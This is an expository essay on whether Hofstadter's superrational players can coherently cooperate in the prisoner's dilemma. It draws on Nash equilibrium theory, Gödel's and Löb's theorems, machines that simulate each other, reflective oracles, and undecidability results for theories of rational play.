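Game theorists have analysed players who deduce each other's moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma those players defect. In his 1950 doctoral thesis, John Nash asked what a rational prediction of play would look like. He assumed, in a passage quoted by Artemov, that the prediction is unique and that the players "should be able to deduce and make use of it". *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reports that this way of motivating equilibrium appears in none of Nash's other publications, although it became very influential.

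Uniqueness here is much the same as decisiveness, and Hofstadter also wants players who can deduce the answer. But he can't let them make use of it in the way Nash intended, which is to choose the best reply to what they have deduced. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's move is a best reply to the others' moves. In symbols,

$$\pi_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \geq \pi_i(x, s_{-i})$$

for every player *i* and every available move *x*, where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the player's own move and *s<sub>−i</sub>* stands for everyone else's. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection passes this test. Mutual cooperation fails because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by switching.

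The economist Michael Bacharach connected deduction with equilibrium in 1987 through an idea he called transparency of reason. As Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, explains it, if one player reaches a conclusion by deduction from the description of the game and the players' rationality, her opponent must know that she has reached it. Sugden derives this from three standard assumptions:

- The mathematical description of the game is common knowledge.
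- It is common knowledge that each player assigns probabilities to the other's moves and chooses the move with the highest average payoff.
- Every theorem about the game is common knowledge.

Transparency resembles the sameness premise, but it means only that Bob can follow Ann's reasoning about what she does, and so predict her move. It doesn't require him to make the same move, and it applies to asymmetric games as well as symmetric ones. If a proof shows that Ann goes to the boxing, Bob can follow the proof without wanting to go himself.

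Suppose we can prove, from premises the players share, which move Ann and Bob must each make. Ann can deduce the same proof, so she can predict Bob's move and, being rational, chooses a best reply to it. The move the proof assigns to her must therefore be a best reply to Bob's, and the same is true for Bob. So a unique solution that the players can deduce is a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the theory proved that both players cooperate, Ann would deduce that Bob cooperates, and her best reply would be to defect. So under these assumptions the theory can't prove that both cooperate. If it proves that both defect, Ann deduces that Bob defects, and her best reply is to defect, which is consistent with the theory. Reasoning as Ann does doesn't protect Bob, because if he were going to cooperate, she could reproduce his reasoning and see that she can safely exploit him.

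Artemov makes the argument more exact. He calls a list of moves a solution if the rules of the game, including the assumptions about rationality, logically imply that everyone plays it. It is a definitive solution if the rules also imply that every player knows the whole list. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma are rational but don't know that about each other, mutual defection is a solution but not a definitive one, because each defects without knowing what the other will do. Mutual defection is definitive if the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge. Artemov proves that when the players are rational, every definitive solution is a Nash equilibrium.

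These results don't show that every game has a solution. Sugden stresses that even when a game has only one Nash equilibrium, we can conclude that rational players will reach it only if we also assume that the game has a unique solution. He regards that assumption as an act of faith. In *What is rational about Nash equilibria?*, Risse (2000) reviews six arguments for playing Nash equilibrium strategies in one-off games, including the argument from transparency, and concludes that each either fails entirely or has very limited scope.

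This scepticism is no help to Hofstadter in the prisoner's dilemma, because dominance supports defection there without any premise about transparency or uniqueness.

### Where Hofstadter departs

Hofstadter and the game theorists agree that the players will match. Players who both defect have made the same move, and Nash's theorem about symmetries guarantees that every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all the players follow the same strategy, if they may randomise. Sometimes the two approaches give the same answer. In the corridor game, where players get 1 each if they make different moves and nothing if they match, Tohmé and Viglizzo note that tossing a fair coin is both the superrational mixed strategy and a Nash equilibrium.

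If Ann expects both players to cooperate, a game theorist would have her hold Bob's move fixed and compare 3 with 5, while Hofstadter would have her assume that Bob's move will match hers and compare 3 with 1. Hofstadter grants that players who feel that their decisions are independent of the others' should defect, but he denies that superrational players are in that position.

Artemov's theorem holds for every definition of rationality at least as demanding as one he takes from the game theorist Robert Aumann. By that definition, a player is irrational if she knows that another move would have given her a higher payoff. Artemov works out that payoff by changing her move and holding the other players' moves fixed. Superrationality has to reject this way of comparing moves, so it can't be ordinary rationality with something added.

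Demski, in a short online entry on superrationality, describes the principle as reasoning as if you had control over the other player's policy. This describes the calculation accurately, but Ann has no such control, so the calculation needs defending. Equal moves doesn't imply that she has it either. If both players are going to cooperate, equal moves is true, but we can't infer from that what Bob would have done if Ann had defected.

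Sugden also objects to treating a rational opponent's move as a fixed fact about the world. The statistician Leonard Savage developed the standard theory of rational choice for what Sugden calls games against nature, where the chooser is uncertain about something like the weather, which doesn't depend on her options. Sugden calls it "a fundamental error" to extend the theory to another player's move, which depends on what he expects her to do. To assign a probability to Bob's move, Ann needs to know what probability he assigns to hers, and so on without end.

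Sugden objects that Ann may have no grounds for any particular belief about Bob. This differs from Hofstadter's claim that Bob's move goes along with hers, and in the prisoner's dilemma she can defect without settling on a belief. But Sugden's own proposal comes closer to Hofstadter's. He imagines Ann and Bob in separate rooms, each with a red key and a white key. If both press red, they win £10 each. If both press white, they win £100 each. If they press different keys, they win nothing. It seems obvious that both should press white, yet his three assumptions don't imply it. White is Ann's best move only if Bob is likely enough to press white, and the same is true for Bob. Both pressing red is also a Nash equilibrium.

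Game theorists sometimes imagine a book of correct advice for every game. Sugden asks whom the book is for. If it advises Ann and Bob separately, it can only tell each to match what the other is likely to do. If it advises them as a team, like a book on bridge, it can tell them to press the white keys. Sugden acknowledges that the same approach would recommend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and that it "threatens to subvert game theory".

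Superrationality gives the team's answer in both games, but Ann's reasons for following it differ. Once she expects Bob to press white, her own winnings give her a reason to do the same. Expecting him to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma gives her no such reason to cooperate. Sugden suggests that members of a team may not need a self-interested reason, and that it may be a mistake to ask why each should follow the team's answer as an individual. Hofstadter can't accept that, because his players care only about their own winnings.

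### Deducing a rational move

Bonanno's *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information* (1991) comes closest to writing out the kind of theory of play Hofstadter needs. Bonanno starts with a description of the game and the statement that each player is rational, rather than with Nash equilibrium or what players know about each other. He calls a list of strategies a rational solution if it follows logically from that description and statement. He argues that players who share a method of reasoning, an understanding of "rational" and the same starting assumptions "must all reach the same conclusion".

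Bonanno's players reach the same conclusion, which resembles Hofstadter's assumption, but their conclusion is a complete list of what each player does. Ann and Bob may both conclude that she goes left and he goes right, so their agreement about the solution doesn't imply that they make the same move.

Bonanno needs a rule for when a move is irrational, but the obvious one produces a contradiction even with a single player. Under this rule, a rational player doesn't make a move that pays at most some amount if another move pays at least some larger amount. Suppose the player must choose one of three boxes, which contain $0, $1 and $2.

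1. By the rule, if she is rational, she doesn't take the $0 box.
2. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. So if she is rational, it is true that "if she takes the $0 box, she gets $15".
3. The $2 box leads to at most $2, and the $0 box now leads to at least $15. By the rule, if she is rational, she doesn't take the $2 box.
4. The rule also excludes the $1 box, since the $2 box pays more. But she has to take one of the three, so she can't be rational.

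Bonanno blames the proof's circularity. It assumes that the player is rational, derives what she won't do, and then uses that result to judge what is rational for her. He therefore adds the restriction that, in working out what a player's moves lead to, you may assume that the other players are rational but not that she is.

The treatment of "if" also means that some of Bonanno's rational solutions aren't Nash equilibria. Suppose that Ann can end a game at once, for 0, or let Bob choose between a move that gives her −1 and one that gives her 2. Bob's payoffs favour the first, so if both are rational, Ann ends the game. Since Bob never gets to choose, "if Bob has to choose, he picks the move that gives Ann 2" counts as true. A rational solution can therefore include that strategy for Bob, even though Ann's best response to it would be to let him choose. This doesn't help Hofstadter avoid Nash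 equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, because it depends on a player who never moves, and in that game both players move.

Bonanno doesn't discuss superrationality, but we can apply his restricted rule to it. By itself, the rule doesn't settle the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating can yield as much as 3 and defecting as little as 1, so neither move is guaranteed to yield more. If we add equal moves to the description of the game, defecting yields exactly 1 and cooperating exactly 3, so the rule excludes defection and a rational Ann cooperates. (If T also contained dominance, it would also prove that she defects.) With equal moves in the description, a very weak notion of rationality is enough to reach Hofstadter's conclusion.

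The rules of the game allow one player to defect while the other cooperates, so the description of the game shouldn't include the assumption that both make the same move. Hofstadter's premise is that *rational* players choose alike. To conclude from this premise that she and Bob will make the same move, Ann has to assume that both of them are rational. Under Bonanno's restriction, she can't assume her own rationality when she works out what her own moves lead to.

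If we lift the restriction, the trouble with the boxes returns. Ann deduces from her own rationality and Bob's that their moves match, and then that she cooperates. Since she doesn't defect, "if I defect, I get $15" counts as true. Cooperating pays her at most $3, so the rule now excludes cooperation as well, and she has proved that she and Bob can't both be rational. To use the sameness premise safely, she needs a reading of "if I defect, I get $15" that doesn't make it true just because she has proved she won't defect.

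## Can reasoners assume that their own reasoning is consistent?

Obedience is the claim that a player makes whatever move the theory of play proves she makes. An outside observer can easily accept it, but Ann reasons within that theory and may want to use obedience as a premise when deciding what to do. Formal systems that include arithmetic can prove little about their own reliability. If Ann assumes that her proofs about both of her moves are reliable, she can prove both that she cooperates and that she defects.

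### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of proof. The first is that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it can express a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem needs only some basic axioms for addition and multiplication, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while the usual proofs of the second need a little more. Peano arithmetic (PA) is more than enough for both. Arithmetic with addition alone is too weak, and Presburger showed in 1929 that it is complete. The small theory of play with four models contains no arithmetic, so Gödel's theorems don't apply to it. It leaves Ann's move open because it has so few axioms.

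Multiplication matters because it lets a system express claims about its own proofs. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns "T proves A" into a statement about numbers. Logicians abbreviate that statement as □A. Gödel then constructed a sentence G for which T proves

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg\Box G.$$

In words, G is true if and only if T doesn't prove it. Suppose T did prove G. Then T would also prove □G, because any actual proof can be checked line by line within T. But T would also prove ¬□G, which follows from G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G.

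The second theorem follows because T can carry out that argument too. T proves "if T is consistent, then T doesn't prove G", and therefore "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, which no consistent T does. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists the three conditions on □ that make this work:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
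- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A.

This doesn't rule out knowing whether PA is consistent. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that it is, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. A proof inside PA would give us little reason to believe in its consistency anyway, since an inconsistent PA would also prove itself consistent.

The second theorem also shows that a consistent system can be unsound. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is, so we can add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. The resulting system proves two false statements, that PA is inconsistent and that the system itself is inconsistent. Someone who reasoned in it would never derive a contradiction, but she would wrongly conclude that her own reasoning was inconsistent. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (Assadi and Salehi, 2020) describes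 a hierarchy of conditions between consistency and soundness.

### Löb's theorem

Ann would like T to be sound, at least about her own moves. T can't express "everything T proves is true" in a single sentence, but for each sentence A it can express

$$\Box A \rightarrow A,$$

or "if T proves A, then A". Someone who accepts T would presumably accept every sentence of this form. Yet Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves such a sentence only when it already proves A. Löb's theorem states that, under the three conditions above, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

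Löb's theorem resembles a paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then what S says holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. That is S itself, so S is true and Santa Claus exists. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". The substitution blocks the paradox because T can't in general infer A from □A, so the argument reaches A only when T has □A → A as an extra premise.

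A shorter proof uses Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves □A → A.
2. Add ¬A to T as an axiom, and call the new system T′. Since T′ proves ¬A, it also proves ¬□A, the statement that T doesn't prove A.
3. If T′ were inconsistent, T would prove A, because assuming ¬A would lead to a contradiction. So if T doesn't prove A, T′ is consistent. T′ can follow this reasoning too, so it proves that T′ is consistent.
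4. By the second theorem, T′ is inconsistent.
5. Therefore T proves A.

Sevilla Molina's *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* skips step 3, but that step is needed because ¬□A is about what T proves, whereas Gödel's second theorem is about what T′ proves about T′. We can also derive Gödel's second theorem from Löb's theorem. If A is a contradiction, □A → A amounts to "T is consistent", and Löb's theorem implies that T proves this only if T proves a contradiction.

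It is unclear who found the shorter proof. Koskensilta (2012), in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, notes that some logicians credit Georg Kreisel and others credit Saul Kripke, who showed it to colleagues in 1967. Smorynski (2012), in the same online discussion, recalls that he wrote to Kreisel about the proof and that Kreisel denied ever having seen it.

### Other meanings of "consistent"

People also call players "consistent" when they make the same choice, but this has little to do with logical consistency. Two players who share an inconsistent theory can both cooperate every time, and sharing a consistent theory doesn't guarantee that they make the same move, as in the Battle of the Sexes, where the players choose between boxing and ballet.

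An assumption is consistent with a theory if adding it doesn't produce a contradiction. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the word in roughly this way. It considers two programs that each cooperate only if they can prove that the other does, and remarks that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both "seem philosophically consistent". Consistency is weak support for either outcome, since equal moves and unequal moves are each consistent with the small theory of play, though they can't both be true.

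Economists call preferences consistent if they are orderly. For example, if Ann prefers boxing to ballet and ballet to the cinema, she should prefer boxing to the cinema. Someone with circular preferences may make bad trades, but she need not believe a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out knowing that one's own preferences are orderly.

### Trusting proofs about your own move

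A theorist who studies T from the outside can safely require players to follow its proofs. Ann looks for a proof in T that assigns her a move, then makes that move. If T is consistent, this rule never requires Ann to make two different moves, and T doesn't need to contain any claim about its own proofs.

But Hofstadter's players are supposed to reason about their own reasoning, so they need obedience as a premise inside T. Neither Hofstadter nor Löb works out what happens then, but we can do it in a few lines. Suppose that T contains Peano arithmetic, the axiom that Ann makes exactly one of her two moves, and these two axioms:

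$$\Box C(a) \rightarrow C(a), \qquad \Box D(a) \rightarrow D(a).$$

Here □ means "provable in T", where T includes the two new axioms. (Gödel's method of self-reference allows axioms to refer to the system they belong to.) Then:

1. T proves □C(a) → C(a), because it is an axiom.
2. So T proves C(a), by Löb's theorem.
3. T proves □D(a) → D(a), because it is an axiom.
4. So T proves D(a), by Löb's theorem.
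5. T proves that Ann doesn't play both C and D, by the rules of the game.
6. Lines 2, 4 and 5 contradict each other, so T is inconsistent.

The derivation doesn't depend on payoffs or on Bob, so the contradiction isn't specific to the prisoner's dilemma. It arises in any choice between two mutually exclusive moves.

The second theorem explains why. The two axioms and the rule that Ann makes only one move together imply that T doesn't prove both C(a) and D(a). An inconsistent system would prove both, so T has in effect proved its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

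It would be safer to give Ann a rule of inference instead of the two axioms. The rule would let her conclude C(a) once she has *proved* □C(a). If T proves only true things about its own proofs, this adds nothing new, because a proof of □C(a) means that T proves C(a). Raymond Smullyan's *Forever Undecided*, which turns these theorems into puzzles about people's beliefs, similarly calls a reasoner stable if, whenever he believes that he believes something, he believes it. The axioms are more dangerous than the rule because Ann can use them before she knows whether any proof exists.

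### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to drop one of the two axioms. Suppose that Ann trusts proofs that she cooperates and defects by default:

$$C(a) \leftrightarrow \Box C(a).$$

She plays C if T proves that she does, and D otherwise. By Löb's theorem T proves C(a), so she cooperates. But suppose that she plays D if T proves that she does, and C otherwise. By the same argument, she then defects. Whoever picks the default has picked her move, and the payoffs play no part in it. So this version of Ann cooperates, but not because cooperation is a good idea. (In the programs that Barasz and colleagues study, the proofs are about the opponent's move, which makes the rule more useful.)

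Making defection the default also limits how far Ann can trust her own reasoning. If T is consistent, the statement "if T proves that I defect, I defect" is true, because T proves that Ann cooperates and so doesn't prove that she defects. But T can't prove this statement, since by Löb's theorem it would then also prove D(a), contradicting its proof that she cooperates. So T can prove that Ann cooperates if T proves she does, but it can't prove the same for defection.

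Ann could instead search for proofs in a fixed order and act on the first one that settles her move. J. Barkley Rosser used this idea in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first theorem. Under his definition, a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation comes earlier in the list. If we treat "Ann defects" as the negation of "Ann cooperates", we can replace the two axioms with these:

- If a proof that Ann cooperates comes before any proof that she doesn't, she cooperates.
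- If a proof that she doesn't cooperate comes before any proof that she does, she doesn't.

At most one of the two conditions can hold, so Ann always has a move that makes both axioms true. Adding both axioms to the small theory of play and Peano arithmetic gives a consistent theory.

But Ann's move may now depend on the order of the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kreisel with a similar finding in 1953, that a sentence equivalent to its own provability can be provable under one way of expressing provability and not under another. Löb's theorem rules out such differences for the standard □, but not for Rosser's version. *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (2021) discusses how to tailor a Rosser-style definition of provability to make a sentence equivalent to its own provability.

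Ann also loses some of her ability to reason about her reasoning. PA can prove that it is consistent in Rosser's sense, but *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) shows that no Rosser-style definition meets both the second and the third of the conditions on □. So Ann has to give up the principle that she can combine proofs to get new ones, the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable, or both.

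*Proving Unprovability* (Whittle, 2017) raises a more basic objection, that building in consistency like this trivializes the question. The logician Gottlob Frege proposed a system for mathematics that turned out to be inconsistent. If we accept a proof in Frege's system only when no equally short or shorter proof contradicts it, the resulting system never contradicts itself, but it is still clearly inadequate. A theory of play that contained both dominance and equal moves would also be inconsistent, because it would prove both that a rational Ann defects and that she cooperates. If she acted on the first proof she found, the numbering of the proofs would decide whether she defects or cooperates, which Hofstadter and his critics have disputed since 1983.

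Another approach is to use a stronger theory to prove that a weaker one is consistent. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, PA proves that a program which always defects will defect. But PA can't prove that it has no proof that the program cooperates, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 can prove that PA has no such proof.

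A consistent theory may still prove falsehoods about Ann, so consistency doesn't guarantee that she makes the move the theory proves she makes. But we can take the original T, without any axioms about its own proofs, and build a stronger theory T\* by adding the axiom "if T proves that Ann makes this move, she makes it" for each of the two moves. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the new axioms are about proofs in T, not in T\*. If T is sound, T\* is consistent.

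The most natural repair is to extend a theory T to a stronger theory T\*, with new axioms that justify trusting proofs in T. It suits Hofstadter's players badly, because superrational players are supposed to reason at the same level. If Ann reasons in T and Bob in T\*, Bob can trust her proofs about her move, but Ann has no corresponding guarantee for his. If both reason in T\*, the new axioms don't cover the proofs they now use. Adding more levels doesn't help, since each level only justifies trusting proofs from the levels below it.

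*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates the same difficulty with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems. The assistant uses the machine's formal system and reports that it has proved some sentence. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but it can't infer that the sentence is true without checking the proof line by line. Similarly, if Bob phones Ann to say that he has a proof in T that she cooperates, she can't conclude in T that she will cooperate until she sees the proof.

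We could allow Ann to act on □C(a) as if it were C(a). But Weaver points out that this doesn't cover every case, since Ann might prove "C(a) or □C(a)" without being able to prove either half. She still wouldn't be allowed to act, even though both halves support cooperating.

Weaver's solution is a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that someone has a perfect justification for asserting. In his system, A implies that A is assertible. The system then proves that all its theorems are assertible, and even that the statement of its own consistency is assertible. But it has no general principle that assertible sentences are true, and it must give up the law of excluded middle (that every sentence is either true or not) for sentences about assertibility. Weaver shows that restoring either principle brings back paradox. Ann could therefore prove that "I cooperate" is assertible without being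 able to infer that she cooperates. To act on her proof, she would still need a rule from outside the system.

### Do the theorems apply to people?

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about formal systems, so they would apply to one of the friends Hofstadter wrote to only if her conclusions were exactly the statements provable in some formal system with enough arithmetic. To show that the theorems limit what she could conclude, we would also have to assume that the system is consistent.

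It is doubtful that reasoners can assume their own reasoning is consistent. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. Anyone who had accepted the faulty step believed something that contradicts the rest of mathematics. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, but nobody who believed Kempe went on to conclude that 0 = 1. People can hold contradictory beliefs because they don't draw every conclusion that follows from them.

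The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the theorems don't limit human minds, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that his argument fails. Lucas claimed that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, we can see the truth of a sentence that the machine can't prove, so our minds are not machines. If he were right, perhaps Ann could see that her reasoning is sound. But Gödel's argument shows only that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and people can't always tell whether it is.

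Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in 1967, that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one. This offers Ann a better escape. *The Unprovability of Consistency* applies Löb's theorem to a person's mathematical beliefs, assuming that they are consistent with PA and that there is a mechanical test for whether something is one of them. If Ann can conclude from her beliefs that "1 + 1 = 3 doesn't follow from my beliefs", then 1 + 1 = 3 does follow from them. But the argument requires her to identify exactly which beliefs are hers. She can believe that her beliefs are consistent, in the loose way most of us do, without being able to list them.

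The principle that whatever Ann knows is true leads to similar trouble. If she knew a sentence equivalent to "Ann doesn't know this sentence", it would be true, and so she wouldn't know it. Therefore she doesn't know it, which makes it true. But Ann can follow this proof too, so it seems she would then know the sentence. Ahrenbach (2024) argues that most standard logics of knowledge and belief break down for reasoners who can reflect on such sentences, though he identifies some that don't.

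Hofstadter could avoid the theorems by saying that human reason isn't a formal system, or that people don't know which system they use. But he also wants reason to compel everyone the way arithmetic does, and the looser his idea of reason, the less clear it is that Ann and Bob must get the same answer.

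## Can a theory of rational play always give an answer?

Hofstadter argues that everyone who reasons will reach the same answer "if reasoning dictates an answer". That condition holds for long division, which he uses as a comparison, because every division has an answer, but it may not hold for a theory of play. Two moves may tie for best, or the theory may have too few axioms, like the small theory of play with its four models. We could fix those problems with a tie-breaking rule or a few more axioms about rational players. But in some games the problem comes from the players' reasoning about each other, and more axioms don't always help.

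### Machines that simulate each other

When Martin Gardner called to say he would defect, he complained about endless regresses. If the others all do X, he should do Y, but they will anticipate that and do Z, and so on.

The economist Ken Binmore gave this complaint a mathematical form. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he remarked that he could easily name ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one. The second part (1988) explored what it takes to model rational players as computing machines. According to *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010), he thought machines suited players who reach equilibrium through "careful reasoning" before and during the game.

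The players in this model are Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited time and memory, and they exchange complete descriptions of their programs before they move. A universal Turing machine can run any program from its description, so Ann's machine could try to predict Bob's move by running his program. But if Bob's program begins by running Ann's, each simulation contains another and neither machine ever moves. A machine can't both predict its opponent perfectly and take part in the game. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's conclusion that in this sense "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal".

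Better programming wouldn't help. Suppose someone has written a predictor, a program that takes the descriptions of any two machines and always works out correctly what the first will play against the second. We could then build a contrarian machine, which asks the predictor what its opponent will do and does the reverse. Let it play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself:

- If the predictor's answer is that the copy cooperates, the contrarian machine defects. The copy runs the same program on the same input, so it defects too, and the prediction was wrong.
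- If the answer is that the copy defects, both machines cooperate, and the prediction was wrong again.

So the predictor can't exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

The contrarian machine plays the prisoner's dilemma badly, since it cooperates with defectors, but being contrary makes sense in other games. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if they match and Bob wins if they differ. As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, two deterministic machines can't both predict each other in this game. If Ann's machine is going to play heads, Bob's will predict this and play tails, but then Ann's will predict that and play tails too.

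In the prisoner's dilemma, Gardner's regress stops after one step, because defecting is the best reply to either move. A machine that always defects therefore gives the best reply to every opponent without reading the opponent's program. A player who wants to cooperate only with cooperators must predict what the opponent will do, and two such players who try to predict by simulating each other will never finish.

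Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the diagonal argument by making some predictions random. Their machines can query a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether the probability that a given machine outputs 1 is greater than some number *p*. The machine in question may itself use the oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. A machine that queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then does the reverse, therefore outputs 1 half the time, without contradiction. Machines that use such an oracle to maximise their own payoffs always play a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the method to players who don't know which game they are in, and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

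This doesn't bring cooperation back. To apply the method to the prisoner's dilemma, rescale the payoffs so that 5 becomes 1 and 0 stays 0. Each machine asks the oracle whether the following quantity is more than ½:

$$\frac{1 + (\text{payoff from D}) - (\text{payoff from C})}{2}.$$

It is 0.7 if the other machine cooperates and 0.6 if the other defects. The oracle must therefore answer yes, and both machines defect. (They compare payoffs by changing their own move while leaving the opponent's program alone, which a superrational player would refuse to do.)

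### A move that nobody can rule out

In *Undecidable Statements in Game Theory*, Ewerhart (1997) studied players who act only on what their assumptions provably imply. He built the theory inside Peano arithmetic, using numbers to represent strategies. A strategy is impossible for a player if the assumptions about her imply that she doesn't choose it, and *provably* impossible if Peano arithmetic proves this. A rational player rules out the strategies that are provably impossible for her opponent and picks a best reply to those that remain.

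Ewerhart then uses Gödel's method of self-reference to state that Ann is rational in this sense and assumes that Bob is too, where Bob makes the same assumption about her. He calls this commonly assumed rationality, and tests it on a small centipede game, in which the players take turns to stop or go on:

- Ann can stop at once, which gives her 2 and Bob −1.
- If she goes on, Bob can stop, which gives Ann 0 and Bob 1.
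- If he goes on too, Ann ends the game. She can take 3 and leave Bob 0, or take 1 and leave him 2.

The textbook solution works backwards from the end. Ann would take the 3, so Bob would do better to stop. She can foresee that, so she stops at once. But in Ewerhart's theory, nobody can prove that Bob would stop:

1. The theory proves that Ann doesn't go on with the plan of taking 1, because stopping at once gives her 2 whatever Bob does.
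2. Bob should therefore stop, provided that the theory doesn't also rule out Ann's plan of going on and taking 3. If it ruled out both plans, he would have no basis for guessing what she would do at the end.
3. So to prove that Bob stops, the theory has to prove that it does *not* rule out the plan of taking 3.
4. An inconsistent theory would rule out everything, so this would amount to a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove that.

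The statement "it is impossible for Bob to go on" is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic is consistent". It is true but unprovable, so whether Bob can go on is formally undecidable. Ann can't rule out Bob going on, so the theory allows her either to stop at once or to go on in the hope of getting 3.

An outsider who accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent can see that Bob won't go on. Ewerhart gives a mechanical procedure for determining which strategies are possible and which are provably possible. The players can't reach the outsider's conclusion because they can use only what the theory proves.

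This problem doesn't arise in his theory for the prisoner's dilemma. A strategy is impossible in the theory exactly when it isn't a best reply to the opponent's remaining strategies. Cooperating is never a best reply, whichever of the opponent's strategies remain, so Peano arithmetic proves that a rational player doesn't cooperate, without having to show that anything is unprovable.

The theory's answer depends on the rule for choosing a reply, which Ewerhart leaves open. If we replace "give a best reply" with "cooperate, whatever remains", Peano arithmetic proves just as easily that a rational player cooperates. So Hofstadter and the believers in dominance can each have a theory that answers this game, but they disagree about which rule should be called rational.

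Ewerhart's solution is to give each player a private model of the other, covering what the other assumes, how he reaches conclusions and how those conclusions affect his moves. Ann's assumptions may then differ from the ones Bob expects her to have, which makes the reasoning less circular. Ewerhart argues that this avoids undecidability, though at one point he says only that it mitigates the problem. Hofstadter would have to give up something important to adopt this solution, because he tried to set up his experiment so that everyone would have the same picture of the situation.

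### What the players can work out together

Sugden had called it an act of faith to assume that a game has a unique solution, and he later studied what players can conclude without that assumption. In *Common reasoning in games*, Cubitt and Sugden (2014) give the players a shared set of axioms and inference rules, which they call common reason. The axioms specify which moves are permissible for a player, given what the others might do. Obedience appears in its safer form, as a rule of inference: if a player has reason to accept a recommendation, the others may infer that she will follow it. Cubitt and Sugden prove that the resulting theory is consistent for any coherent standard of rationality.

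Common reason may not settle whether a move is permissible. The players start with no predictions about each other. At each stage they derive recommendations, predict that everyone will follow them, and see what else those predictions imply. After finitely many stages, they reach no further conclusions.

In a centipede game much like Ewerhart's, the reasoning stops before it reaches a full answer. It can exclude Ann's plan of going on and taking the smaller amount, and it can show that Bob may stop. But it can't determine whether Ann's other plan for going on is excluded, so it can't determine whether Bob may also go on.

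Cubitt and Sugden contrast this with Aumann's standard approach, which sorts moves into those that rational players might make and those they never make, with no third category. They also require players to be cautious, meaning that each must assign a positive probability to every move that is rational for another player. With their payoffs, the standard approach then implies that Ann must stop at once. Stopping is rational only if she is at least two-thirds sure that Bob would stop, yet she knows that he is indifferent because he never gets to move. She has no basis in the description of the game for expecting him to break the tie by stopping.

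For some games, adding axioms cannot make a theory of rational play give an answer. Suppose Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at a hotel, where each can eat in his room or in the restaurant. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. Each gets 0 if he meets the man he is avoiding and 1 otherwise. A cautious guest may eat in the restaurant only if the man he is avoiding may not eat there.

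If Tom may go to the restaurant, then Harry may not, so Dick may, which means that Tom may not. If Tom may not go, then Harry may, so Dick may not, which means that Tom may. Any theory that settled who may go would therefore contradict itself, so common reason does not determine the answer. It does establish that each may eat in his room.

A symmetric game with two players has a related problem. Two drivers approach each other on a road with one shared overtaking lane. Overtaking gains them nothing, and they crash if both pull out. Under the same standard, either driver may pull out only if the other may not. A complete answer would therefore have to treat the drivers differently, even though the game is the same for both. Superrationality advises both to stay in lane, because each gets 1 if both stay and 0 if both pull out.

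In the prisoner's dilemma, common reason settles everything at the first stage. Defecting is best whatever the other might do, so it is permissible and cooperating isn't. Cubitt and Sugden don't discuss superrationality, but we can put it into their framework in two ways:

- The rule "cooperate, whatever you predict" gives a consistent theory in which both players cooperate.
- The rule "make the same move as you predict the other will make" gives no answer at all. The players start without predictions, so the rule never recommends anything from which they could derive one.

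The second rule suggests that Hofstadter's "benign circle" needs a starting point.

Hu and Kaneko (2014), in *Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation*, show without using any arithmetic that a theory of rational play can fail to give an answer. They formalise Nash's theory of how a player predicts the other's move, for two players who don't randomise. Nash equilibria are interchangeable if, whenever Ann plays her part of one and Bob plays his part of another, the result is still an equilibrium. If a game's equilibria are interchangeable, Ann can prove of each move either that it is a possible decision for her or that it isn't. If they aren't, there is at least one move for which she can prove neither, and she may be unable to notice this.

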